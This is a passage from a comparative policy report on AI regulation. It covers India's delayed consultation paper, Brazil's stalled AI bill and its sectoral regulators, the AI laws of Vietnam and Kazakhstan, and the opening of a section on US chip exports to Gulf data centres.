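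A second influence was probably dependence on foreign companies. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) reported that a restriction on access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June had revived talk of sovereign AI in India. But that report appeared on 16 June, after Vaishnaw's interview, and losing access to a model is more a reason to build one than to regulate. Deepfakes and strain on the courts may have added to the pressure. In May the Supreme Court took up the case of a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh who had cited four judgments invented by AI, and on 2 July it set aside two tribunals' orders that relied on fake precedents.

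Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on progress in AI, at a time of global concern about what it means for encryption. A paper written in October could have been out of date by December, but the ministry could give the same reason next month and the month after. When ChatGPT made the EU's draft AI law outdated, legislators added a chapter and carried on. India is only at the stage of a consultation paper, which is meant to ask questions, so it could publish one with the section on frontier models marked as unfinished.

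India's policy on copyright and AI has also fallen behind schedule. A government committee finished its first paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. It had not prepared the second by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Whom the law should bind

No draft exists yet, so the dispute is about what it should contain. Vaishnaw wants the consultation paper to cover safety, security, deepfakes and worker retraining. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) also lists psychological risks. Vaishnaw still thinks no law can be enough on its own and wants techno-legal tools alongside it. In October, he told an audience that "a bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry."

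Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that industry would take "primary responsibility" for tackling AI's risks. This might mean that companies will carry most of the legal duties, as they do under the EU's AI Act, or that they will largely regulate themselves, with the law setting goals. The article doesn't clarify which is meant, though the difference matters greatly to companies.

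Industry's position is clearest from earlier disputes. In March 2024 MeitY told AI companies that they needed the government's permission before releasing "unreliable" models. The companies protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement about two weeks later. They may soon have to fight such advisories again, because under draft rules that MeitY published in March 2026 and revised in April, a platform could lose safe harbour for ignoring the ministry's written advisories. On copyright, the IT industry's association, Nasscom, dissented from the first paper's proposal that developers should pay royalties for training data. Developers have since had a favourable ruling from the Delhi High Court, which on 24 July refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI, finding at that early stage that storing ANI's articles for training counted as fair dealing. Nadkarni, an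 executive at the software company Persistent Systems, expresses the moderate industry view that a central law could bring some order to a growing number of principles and court rulings if it doesn't slow innovation.

Pattanaik objects that nearly all of India's rules apply to platforms and private companies, while the state's own systems decide who gets food aid. In the Telangana case, nobody explained the decision to the widow, no official had to review it, and her family had to prove that it was poor. Pattanaik would adopt the EU's risk classes and hold government to the same standard as business. He also objects that one ministry writes the present rules under the 2000 Act without a vote in Parliament, so it can reverse them as easily as it issued them.

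The second complaint is less clear-cut than the first. Rules that a ministry can change in weeks are useful while the technology moves this fast, but they give poor protection against the ministry itself. India's data-protection act has the same weakness, since it allows the central government to exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. The planned list of approved suppliers wouldn't help either, because it controls who may sell software to a department, and the widow's problem was what officials did with the result. A rule that an official must check a match by hand before cancelling a ration card would have required only a visit to her house.

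On 3 June the Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in all courts and tribunals, an example of what rules for the state could look like. The draft, prepared by the Court's own committee, would forbid AI from deciding cases, passing sentence or scoring defendants for bail. Courts would have to assess each system before using it, audit it every year, and keep a register of systems and a record of incidents. Each High Court would also need an emergency plan for carrying on by hand if a system failed. This would make it practical to stop a system, but would not settle who has the authority to do so. Comments closed on 20 June, and the regulations were still a draft at the start of July.

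## Brazil: regulators act while the AI bill waits in Congress

India has promised an AI law but hasn't yet published a draft. Brazil has had a complete text since 10 December 2024, when its Senate passed Bill 2338/2023, a risk-based law with bans, duties and fines. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, still has not voted on it. Meanwhile, regulators for data protection, medicine, telecoms and elections have written or tested their own rules, and the government has drawn up a plan to spend R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion) on AI.

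### What the Senate passed

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023, after a commission of jurists had worked on it for a year. The official record of the Senate's vote, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators against, though some later summaries call the vote unanimous.

The bill would ban AI systems built to push people into harmful behaviour, exploit their vulnerabilities, predict crimes from someone's personality or past, or produce child sexual abuse material. It would also ban autonomous weapons and some forms of social scoring by the state. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) gives the fullest account in English. Zanatta and Rielli work for Data Privacy Brasil, a research group that helped the jurists. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) objects that the bill exempts national defence without adding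 safeguards, which would leave the weapons ban covering very little.

The bill would also ban live facial recognition in public places, with four exceptions. Police could use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's permission, to find victims or missing people, to catch someone in the act of a fairly serious crime, or to execute arrest warrants. The last exception is very broad, because finding people with warrants requires scanning everyone who walks past the camera.

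*Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society groups, calls for a complete ban on police use of facial recognition. It cites a man whom police wrongly detained at a stadium and an elderly man whom São Paulo's system confused with a fugitive rapist. The coalition complains that the exceptions in the Senate's ban would legalise much of what police already do. This is one way that deploying AI first can shape a law, since the state already had the cameras when senators wrote it.

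Several of the other bans apply only to systems "with the purpose of" causing the harm. Zanatta and Rielli think the bill would forbid chatbots that play characters and encourage dangerous behaviour, and mention a 14-year-old American who died after using one compulsively. The coalition reads the text more narrowly, so that a tool that can generate child abuse images would escape the ban if its maker hadn't built it for that purpose. The coalition's reading fits the wording better, although another paragraph requires developers to take measures against the banned uses.

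The bill lists a dozen kinds of high-risk AI system, including software that screens job applicants, selects students, decides who gets welfare, ranks emergency calls or helps to diagnose illness. Before such a system goes into use, its developer or the organisation using it must assess its effects on people's rights and publish the conclusions, apart from trade secrets. Under Article 12 a company "may" first check which risk class its system belongs to, and the coalition wants to change this to "shall". Regulators could add new uses to the list after public consultation, which is helpful because the text predates the spread of AI agents.

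The bill would give anyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, to privacy and to protection from discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human to review it. Trade secrets would limit the explanation, and the last three rights would depend on what is technically possible.

The high-risk list omits credit scoring, which earlier versions and the EU's list include. A customer turned down by a bank's software would have to rely on Brazil's 2018 data-protection law, which lets people request a review of a fully automated decision. But a presidential veto in 2019 removed the requirement that a human carry out the review.

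**General-purpose models.** According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the bill puts specific duties on general-purpose AI that carries "systemic risk", meaning possible significant harm to individual and social rights. Unlike the EU's computing threshold, this definition depends on harm, so a regulator would have to judge each model. Shortly before the vote, senators weakened this part by deleting a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before a commercial release. Brasil de Fato, a news site, reported that the government and the opposition, who were arguing about disinformation, made a deal that allowed the bill through committee.

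**Copyright.** A developer would have to publish a summary of the protected works it used. Authors, artists and publishers could refuse to let it use their work. It would have to pay the rights holders whose work it used, but only those who live in Brazil, and the amount would depend on the developer's size. Research organisations, museums, libraries and schools could use works for non-commercial purposes without paying.

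Marcasur's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate* gives the maximum fine as R$50 million (roughly $10 million) or 2% of turnover. As in the data-protection law, R$50 million is the ceiling for each violation. A company with sales of R$10 billion in Brazil would therefore risk at most 0.5% of those sales per violation, far below the EU's 7% maximum.

### What is European and what is Brazilian

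Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's memo on the original text, described the bill as largely inspired by European legislation. The risk classes, the bans, most of the high-risk list and the idea of systemic risk have European counterparts.

The Brazilian bill's most original part is payment for training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and to respect publishers' refusals to let their work be used, but it creates no right to payment. The Brazilian bill also gives more rights to the people a system affects. The EU Act includes a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but most of its text concerns the duties of companies.

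Zanatta and Rielli see enforcement as a third difference. They contrast the EU's centralised system, which has an AI Office, with a Brazilian network of existing regulators. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate the network, while the health regulator, the central bank and others would keep their own sectors. This contrast is overstated, since the EU also leaves enforcement of its high-risk rules to national authorities. But Brazil did consider a single central authority in 2024, and businesses successfully opposed it.

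At the request of the National Confederation of Industry, the Senate's rapporteur (the member who writes a committee's report on a bill) also removed from the bill workers' right to take part in impact assessments and limits on mass layoffs. By December 2024, the banking federation and the federation of São Paulo's manufacturers supported the bill, as did the civil society coalition and well-known musicians. Copyright was the most contested part left.

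### Why the Chamber hasn't voted

A special committee of the Chamber held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025) reports that 33.1% of the outside speakers came from the private sector, 27.7% from government and 21.6% from civil society, while 15% were researchers. The mix varied a lot by subject. At the hearing on national competitiveness, two thirds of the speakers came from companies and none from civil society or universities.

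Speakers at the hearings reopened questions that the Senate had already answered. They disagreed about how to define AI, whether to regulate models or the systems built on them, and whether public bodies should follow the same rules as companies. They also disagreed about whether to create a new regulator or strengthen ANPD and the telecoms regulator, Anatel.

The choice of regulator also had a constitutional problem. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies, so a court could strike down the senators' provision giving ANPD its new role. In December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill to create the regulatory network and name ANPD as coordinator, while the duties stayed in the senators' bill.

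Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, agreed with the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, that Ribeiro would deliver his report on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May, but neither happened. In early June, Motta hoped for a committee vote by 9 June and a final vote that month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). Within days he ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report and the two houses needed to agree first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). In July congressional leaders postponed the vote until after the October general election, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

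On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to the latest official update, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No vote had been reported by early December.

The election no longer explains the AI bill's delay, as it did in the autumn. *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) reports that in early December the Chamber passed a bill to stop large digital platforms favouring their own products, and sent it to the Senate. Deputies evidently had time for a contentious technology bill, so disagreement about the AI bill's text is the more likely obstacle.

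Parts of the bill could also pass separately. In June, a Chamber committee approved a narrower proposal on consumers' rights that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Bill 2338 will survive because it came from the Senate, but the special committee will end under the Chamber's rules, and the next Chamber would need to set up a new one. If deputies amend the text, it must go back to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes.

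### The data protection authority

ANPD already has some power over AI through the data-protection law. Unlike its Emirati and Singaporean counterparts, that law covers government bodies, although ANPD can't fine them. ANPD also has no AI programme of its own to promote, since the science ministry runs the national AI plan. Brazil therefore separates promoting AI from regulating it more clearly than Saudi Arabia, Singapore or India does.

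ANPD has shown that it can stop an AI project. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on Brazilian users' posts and threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day. Meta switched off some of its AI features in Brazil. At the end of August ANPD lifted the order after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier to opt out.

More recently, ANPD has run a regulatory sandbox. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), an article by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, describes the three companies ANPD selected. Metatext makes a platform for securing AI agents, Synapse AI manages railways in real time, and Prevvine builds a medical assistant on customised language models. The first cycle began on 18 March 2026, and ANPD published a report on it on 2 July.

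The report mainly covers how the companies got started. They needed better communication with the University of São Paulo's AI centre, which takes part in the scheme. As safeguards, Metatext tests with artificial data, Synapse replaces details that identify people, and Prevvine has medical professionals assess its system. The law firm's summary mentions no error rates and no system that failed.

The sandbox's three companies can't represent an economy of Brazil's size, and the project is due to end this month. Its later cycles cover security, transparency and data governance, which the bill also covers, so the final results could still be useful to deputies while the bill is pending.

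ANPD's capacity is a bigger concern. Since March 2026 it has also been enforcing a new law that protects children on digital platforms. If Congress makes it the coordinator for AI, this fairly young regulator will have taken on two large jobs in quick succession, which comes close to the premature load bearing that Pritchett and colleagues warned about.

### Rules for phones, courts and campaigns

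Anatel, the telecoms regulator, was among the first to act. In April 2025 it added eight principles for AI to its general rules for telecoms services, including reliability, non-discrimination, privacy and transparency. They bind any operator that uses AI to answer customers, detect fraud or manage its network. The principles are short and set no limit on false fraud alerts, for example, but Anatel can cite them when a customer complains.

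The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, adopted its own binding rules in March 2025. Among other things, they forbid courts to use AI to predict whether someone will reoffend. India's Supreme Court published similar draft rules fifteen months later.

The Superior Electoral Court went furthest. It runs Brazil's elections and writes the detailed rules for them, so it didn't have to wait for Congress. In 2024 it required campaigns to label AI-made material and banned deepfakes of candidates. A candidate who uses one can lose the right to run or, if elected, their seat. For 2026 the court also banned new AI-made material showing candidates, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, and barred AI providers from recommending candidates, even when users ask.

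The blackout addresses a weakness of labels and removal orders. A fake recording that appears the night before an election can do its damage before any judge sees it. Under a complete ban, a platform only has to decide whether a clip is new and AI-made, not whether it is misleading, though AI-made clips can be hard to identify.

It is difficult to say how well the rules worked in October. Court records can show how many posts judges ordered platforms to remove, but not how many fakes the judges missed, many of which would have spread through private WhatsApp groups. Compliance with the ban on recommendations is much easier to check, because anyone can ask a chatbot whom to vote for.

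### A missed tumour

The Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates doctors, adopted rules on AI in February 2026 that took effect on 26 August. Suppose a hospital in Recife uses software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. The software gives a patient's scan a low score, and a radiologist with a long queue agrees. Eight months later, another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the first image.

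Under current rules, the radiologist is responsible for the diagnosis. The council treats AI strictly as support, and the doctor has the final word on diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. The council also forbids AI to communicate a diagnosis directly to patients, so the software could not have sent its result to the patient's phone. The hospital must have internal procedures to ensure that its AI tools are safe, ethical and of good quality. The software probably needs approval as a medical device from Anvisa, the health regulator.

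The patient can complain to the regional medical council, which can discipline the radiologist, and can sue the hospital. Finding out why the software gave a low score is harder, because the data-protection law's right to a review covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, and here a doctor signed the report. The medical council has no authority over the company that made the software or over the developer of a general chatbot that tells someone at home what a cough might mean.

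Under the bill, the software would count as high-risk because a mistake could seriously harm a patient's health. Before introducing it, the company or the hospital would have to assess its effects and publish the conclusions. If the software missed more tumours on images from older machines, the assessment might show this, and a hospital with old machines could choose another product. The patient could ask for an explanation of the score, although the company could withhold trade secrets. Anvisa would enforce the law in its sector, and both the company and the hospital could face fines.

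The right to a human review would add little, because the council already requires a doctor to decide. The bill's main contribution would be to put duties on the software company before anyone is hurt. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy or solve the problem of a tired radiologist deferring to the software.

### The AI plan and the data centres

The government published its Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan in July 2024, five months before the Senate voted on the AI bill. The plan covers 2024 to 2028, and much of its funding is credit for companies.

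| Part of the plan | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation in business | 13.79 | 60% |
| Computing infrastructure and development | 5.79 | 25% |
| Better public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Training and skills | 1.15 | 5% |
| Projects for immediate impact | 0.44 | 2% |
| Support for regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |

The plan allocates about 17 times as much to AI in public services as to regulating AI. Rules cost less than supercomputers, so the ratio alone is weak evidence that regulation is underfunded. But the R$100 million for regulation, spread over several years, would have to cover the work the bill assigns to ANPD and a network of sector regulators, most of which would need to hire people who understand AI systems.

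Like the AI bill, the tax scheme for data centres, Redata, has had trouble in Congress. President Lula created it in September 2025 by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but expires unless Congress approves it within a few months. It suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment for operators that agreed to reserve part of their capacity for the Brazilian market, use clean energy and invest in research in Brazil. The measure expired in February 2026, when the Chamber had approved a replacement but the Senate had not.

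In June, Ribeiro, the rapporteur of the AI bill, asked Congress to prioritise the data-centre incentives but refused to put them into his own bill, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Keeping them separate makes each bill simpler, but combining them would have given companies that want the tax break a reason to accept the AI rules.

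### Would training move abroad?

Supporters of the bill focus on the people AI systems judge, such as a job applicant rejected by software or the man police detained at the stadium. Rules for doctors and phone companies don't protect these people. The coalition argues that facial recognition errors fall hardest on Black Brazilians, whom police already treat as suspects more often. A general law would cover such cases without waiting for each regulator to notice them.

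Technology companies' main warning is that developers will train their models elsewhere if Brazil makes them pay for copyrighted training data. One presentation to the special committee, published by the Câmara dos Deputados (the Chamber), proposed that training not count as copyright infringement and that the law regulate only what a model produces. By July 2026 deputies were discussing whether to delete the whole copyright section, Articles 62 to 66, according to a paper by the bar association IAB Nacional (2026).

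The warning is partly right but overstates the loss. The companies that make frontier models already train them outside Brazil, so the country can't lose that work. It could lose smaller projects, such as a legal assistant that a São Paulo start-up trains on Brazilian books and newspapers. The start-up would pay for its data, while a foreign rival that trained on the same newspapers in Texas might not. Scaling payments to a developer's size reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

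ANPD's dispute with Meta is the closest thing to a test of that warning. Consistent with it, Meta withdrew some AI features, but it returned within months on the regulator's terms, presumably because a market of more than 200 million people was worth it. The case is only mildly reassuring, however, because telling users about training costs much less than paying authors.

Deleting the copyright section wouldn't clearly help developers either. The Culture Ministry argued in a presentation to the same committee, also published by the Câmara dos Deputados, that leaving the section out would burden companies and users. Brazil's current copyright law generally requires permission before use and has no general exception for AI training, so developers could still be sued. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in 2025.

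Charging developers for the commercial use of protected works, rather than for training on them, would address the relocation problem better than either deletion or the Senate's text. Rodrigues and colleagues record a debate over the two options at the hearings. A charge on commercial use in Brazil would be the same for a model trained in Texas as for one trained in São Paulo, so developers could not avoid it by training abroad. It would be harder to calculate, because it is hard to measure how much one newspaper contributed to a chatbot's revenue. Adopting it would also change a section that artists fought to get into the bill and send the text back to the Senate.

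## Vietnam and Kazakhstan: comprehensive AI laws passed early

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law on 10 December 2025, exactly a year after Brazil's Senate approved a bill that is still stalled in the Chamber. In Vietnam, 429 of 434 deputies voted for the law, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025), and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Kazakhstan's parliament adopted its AI law earlier, on 29 October 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 17 November, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, four days before South Korea's.

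Both governments are also putting AI into their own offices. Vietnam's targets for 2030 include every public employee using AI at least weekly and AI support for all online public services, according to Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026). Kazakhstan opened a state supercomputer in July 2025 and created an AI ministry that September.

### What Vietnam's law requires

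Vietnam's law has three risk classes. A high-risk system can do significant harm to someone's life, health or rights, or to national interests. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk. The official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also lists banned acts, such as using fakes of real people to deceive the public and cause serious harm, or exploiting children and other vulnerable groups.

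The provider, whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, classifies the system and has most of the duties. For a high-risk system, it must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, and let people oversee the system and step in. Developers, who build or train systems, must join providers in fixing, suspending or recalling a system after a serious incident. A deployer, such as a school that uses a system, must use it only for its intended purpose and monitor how it behaves.

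Deployers also carry an unusual financial risk, because they must compensate anyone harmed by a high-risk system even if everyone followed the rules, except in cases such as force majeure. They can then ask the provider or developer to repay them, though a contract between them can change this. A victim can therefore sue someone in Vietnam even when the software came from abroad, but a small school might struggle to recover the money from the provider or developer.

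The prime minister's Decision 33 of 30 June 2026 lists 46 high-risk systems. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reports 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in health care and banking, and one in litigation. The health entries concern surgical robots, so the software that missed a tumour in the Brazilian example would not be high-risk in Vietnam. The list omits hiring, which the EU's list and Brazil's bill both include. The entries on ethnic affairs are more original and cover software that scores benefit applications and allocates budgets, similar to the software that went wrong in Telangana.

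Vietnam's law requires a public agency that runs a high-risk AI system to write an impact assessment and publish it, leaving out secrets and personal data. The law exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography. In the UAE, impact assessments of this kind stay inside government.

Vietnam's law does little to regulate frontier models. Providers classify AI systems by risk, and a model counts only as a component of a system, according to Index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. The law mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help to build. It has no equivalent of the extra testing the EU requires for the most powerful models.

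### A foreign chatbot enters Vietnam

If a Canadian company offers the Vietnamese public a chatbot that also makes images, most of its duties come from Decree 142. The government issued the decree on 30 April, and it took effect the next day.

The chatbot isn't among the 46 listed systems, but users could mistake its pictures for photographs, so the company classifies it as medium-risk. The company writes a dossier on the chatbot's purpose, users, main types of input data and risk controls. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), it generally doesn't have to reveal source code or raw training data, and can reuse a data-protection assessment written under Vietnamese law. It then enters the result on an online portal run by the Ministry of Science and Technology. The portal automatically returns an identification code, and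 no official has to read the dossier before the launch.

Vietnam requires a company that provides an AI service to tell users they are talking to AI, and to put machine-readable marks, such as metadata or a digital signature, in images, audio and video. Text doesn't need these marks. A travel agency in Hanoi that uses the service to fake a video of a real singer praising a resort must also add a visible label. These duties came with no grace period, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). But the ministry still had to publish technical guidance when Digital Watch's *Vietnam introduces mandatory labels for AI-generated content* appeared. Until it does, the company can't be sure the ministry will accept its marks.

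Vietnam's law requires no assessment before a medium-risk system launches. If the company sold schools a version that automatically grades and ranks pupils, however, that version would be on the high-risk list. So are self-study tools that use "uncontrolled data sources", which might describe a tutor that searches the open web. Before launching either, the company would have to show that it meets the law's requirements, publish the result and have a legal contact in Vietnam. It could usually assess the system itself, but for some systems it would need an outside certifier and either an office or an authorised representative in the country.

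The missing pieces matter most for testing. In May, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations were licensed to do the assessments. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins was still waiting for guidance on how to carry them out, and didn't know how the rule on representatives would apply to services sold from abroad. The law also sets no maximum error rate, so a company assessing its own pupil-ranking tool must decide what error rate is acceptable.

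The company must send a first report within 72 hours of an urgent serious incident, such as a death, and within five working days of any other serious incident. A fuller report is due within 15 days. Singapore has no such duty. Vietnam's duty will be hard to enforce against the Canadian company, though, because the law requires only foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a contact in Vietnam.

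Companies already operating in Vietnam had to file a transition notice on the portal before 30 June, according to the law firm Viet An Law, but the portal opened only on 28 August. As of early June, the ministry had not announced another way to file. The list of high-risk systems also appeared only on 30 June, so a company filing before the deadline would have had to guess its risk class.

These older systems have more time to meet the law's other requirements. The deadline is 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance, and 1 March 2027 elsewhere. Until then they can keep running unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm.

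### One ministry to fund, supervise and punish

Vietnam's AI law doesn't set any fines. An earlier draft allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's annual revenue in severe cases, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*, but MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* reports that the final text dropped this provision. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* pointed out that authorities can't impose fines until the government issues a decree on penalties. It is unclear whether the government has issued one for the AI law yet.

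The ministry has drafted penalties for the wider digital technology industry. Index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND* reports that organisations could be fined at most 200 million VND, which is less than $8,000. The draft also allows suspensions of up to 24 months, which would worry a large company far more. The offences described in LuatVietnam's *Digital technology violators might face fines of up to VND 200 million* mostly involve false claims for investment incentives, so the draft may not help much with unsafe AI.

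The Ministry of Science and Technology leads on AI policy, inspections and handling violations. It would also manage the National AI Development Fund, which a draft decree sets at 30 trillion dong (about $1.1 billion). According to LuatVietnam's *National AI Development Fund to be founded*, the fund could pay up to 70% of a project's cost. The ministry would then inspect products it had helped fund, as India's safety institute would if it tested the country's sovereign models.

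Vietnam's law commits the state to building and running computing capacity, shared data and Vietnamese language models as a public service, though it doesn't name a national computing centre. Start-ups get vouchers to use these resources. Important applications in essential sectors, which the prime minister will list, must run on national AI infrastructure. This makes it easier to control a system that a hospital or power grid depends on. The requirement could also exclude a foreign chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, however safe it is.

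The sandbox also both promotes and controls AI. It has three levels, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, approves the riskiest trials, such as those involving state secrets. Companies with good results can earn lighter duties under the law. In October Trần Anh Tú, a science ministry official, stressed that a sandbox certificate gives no right to deploy the product afterwards, according to Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026).

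### How businesses and critics see it

Businesses complained mainly about speed. BSA, a software industry group, told the government that officials seemed to be rushing both the draft law and a second legal text, and that a start date of 1 March 2026 would leave companies too little time to comply. BSA was largely right about the timetable, as the decree came two months after the law took effect, the list four months after, and the portal nearly six.

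Critics of the government worry more about the ban on creating or spreading "falsified content" that could seriously harm national security or public order. The wording is broad, and Human Rights Watch has for years criticised Vietnam for jailing people over online posts. In May the police ministry proposed tougher treatment of people who spread fakes made with AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). In August the government issued *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026). Vietnam could therefore punish people for what they post with AI before it punishes companies for unsafe systems, although fines for misusing personal data would also affect companies.

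The law is nine months old, and most duties on older systems aren't due until 2027, so it is too early to judge enforcement as a whole. The duties on labelling and incident reports already apply, and the first cases will probably concern those. The law requires penalties to appear on the portal. The ministry also publishes assessment results there, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). Outsiders should therefore be able to count cases and identify the offenders, which Saudi Arabia's announcements don't allow.

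### Kazakhstan's shorter law

Kazakhstan's law has 31 articles and was the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc that includes Russia, according to Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*. The official text, Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), bans systems that can do any of the following:

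- manipulate people so that they can't make informed decisions, or push them into harmful ones
- exploit someone's age, disability or social position to cause harm
- score people on their behaviour or personal characteristics over time
- process personal data illegally
- sort people by race, politics or religion from biometric data in order to discriminate
- detect emotions without consent
- produce and distribute content that other laws prohibit

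Most of this resembles the EU's list, but the bans on scoring people and detecting emotions allow exceptions "provided for by the laws", so parliament could authorise a state scoring system without amending the AI law. The AI law also doesn't limit live facial recognition in public places, which the EU's law and Brazil's bill restrict.

Kazakhstan's labelling rule is broader than Vietnam's. Anyone who distributes a realistic fake must include a machine-readable mark and a noticeable warning, and the rule covers text as well as images, sound and video. Companies must also tell users when they have used AI to produce goods or services. Read literally, this would require a bakery to tell its customers if it plans deliveries with AI.

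Owners of AI systems have most of the responsibility. They must classify their systems, review the risks at least once a year, keep documentation, and suspend any system at risk of doing something on the banned list. They must also ensure that their systems' output complies with Kazakh law, a demanding standard for a chatbot that can write about anything. People who suffer damage can claim compensation under the Civil Code. The AI law leaves penalties to other statutes, and Tokayev signed a companion law amending several of them on the same day as the AI law, according to *Kazakhstan tightens rules on digital assets and data protection* (Usmanova, 2025).

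Kazakhstan's law assigns risk classes according to what would happen if a system's work were disrupted or stopped. Suppose a bank in Almaty uses software that wrongly rejects loan applicants from poor districts. If the software went offline, staff would go back to reading applications by hand, which suggests a medium risk at most, even though the harm happens while the software is running normally. A regulator could interpret "disruption" to include wrong answers, but that reading isn't explicit in the text.

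The rejected applicant may not have much of a right to an explanation either. The law gives this right to "users", defined as people using the system for a task, which here means the bank. A court might include the applicant, because another article refers to users about whom a system makes decisions. Even then, the owner's user agreement would partly determine what explanation the applicant gets.

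Kazakhstan does not generally require outside testing of high-risk systems. Owners who want a place on an official list of "trusted" systems must have an audit, which checks training data and looks for banned functions, but they can avoid it by not applying. High-risk systems that form part of critical infrastructure, or that build up government databases, must meet the security requirements for state systems.

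Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development writes the rules, supervises compliance and promotes AI. The law does little to separate these jobs, since it defines the goals of regulation as developing AI and encouraging its use. The government chooses an operator for a national AI platform, where companies and agencies can get computing power and data, and can build and test models for a limited time. Ministries must give the operator access to their data, but the security services are exempt. The platform resembles a sandbox, but the law doesn't provide lighter duties for those who use it.

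Kazakhstan's AI law lets developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owner has objected in machine-readable form. Madiyarova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, found no practical way yet to enforce these objections. Copyright owners also have no reliable way to find out whether a developer has ignored one.

### Capacity or copied form?

Vietnam arguably copied the EU's AI Act. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the law's concepts as "lifted" from it. The government also required companies to file on a website that didn't exist, which looks like the imitation of working institutions that Pritchett and colleagues described.

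The later steps suggest otherwise. Within six months of the law taking effect, the government had issued detailed rules, published a list of high-risk systems that differs considerably from Europe's, and opened a public database. The EU, which has far more specialists, has postponed its own high-risk duties. Vietnam's early deadline seems to have forced officials to build things they might have put off under a longer timetable, though companies bore some of the cost. So far, what they have built mostly receives documents. Checking whether providers have classified their systems honestly takes engineers, and the government has not yet shown that it has enough.

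Kazakhstan had less to set up because its law relies on existing rules for classifying and auditing information systems. The law is therefore less likely to overload a new ministry, but the ministry can also more easily do very little, since owners classify their own systems and choose whether to seek an audit.

The first hard test of Vietnam's AI law comes on 1 March 2027, when older systems outside health care, education and finance must comply. Most of the listed systems are in transport, including software that directs traffic and signals, which public bodies often run. The science ministry may then have to tell a city government to suspend a system that the national strategy encouraged the city to install.

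## American chips in Gulf data centres and the conditions attached

The seven states can regulate the AI systems that people use on their territory, but they don't control the supply of the chips that run the strongest systems. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design those chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are buying them in very large numbers, and American export law applies inside their data centres.

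### How a chip licence works

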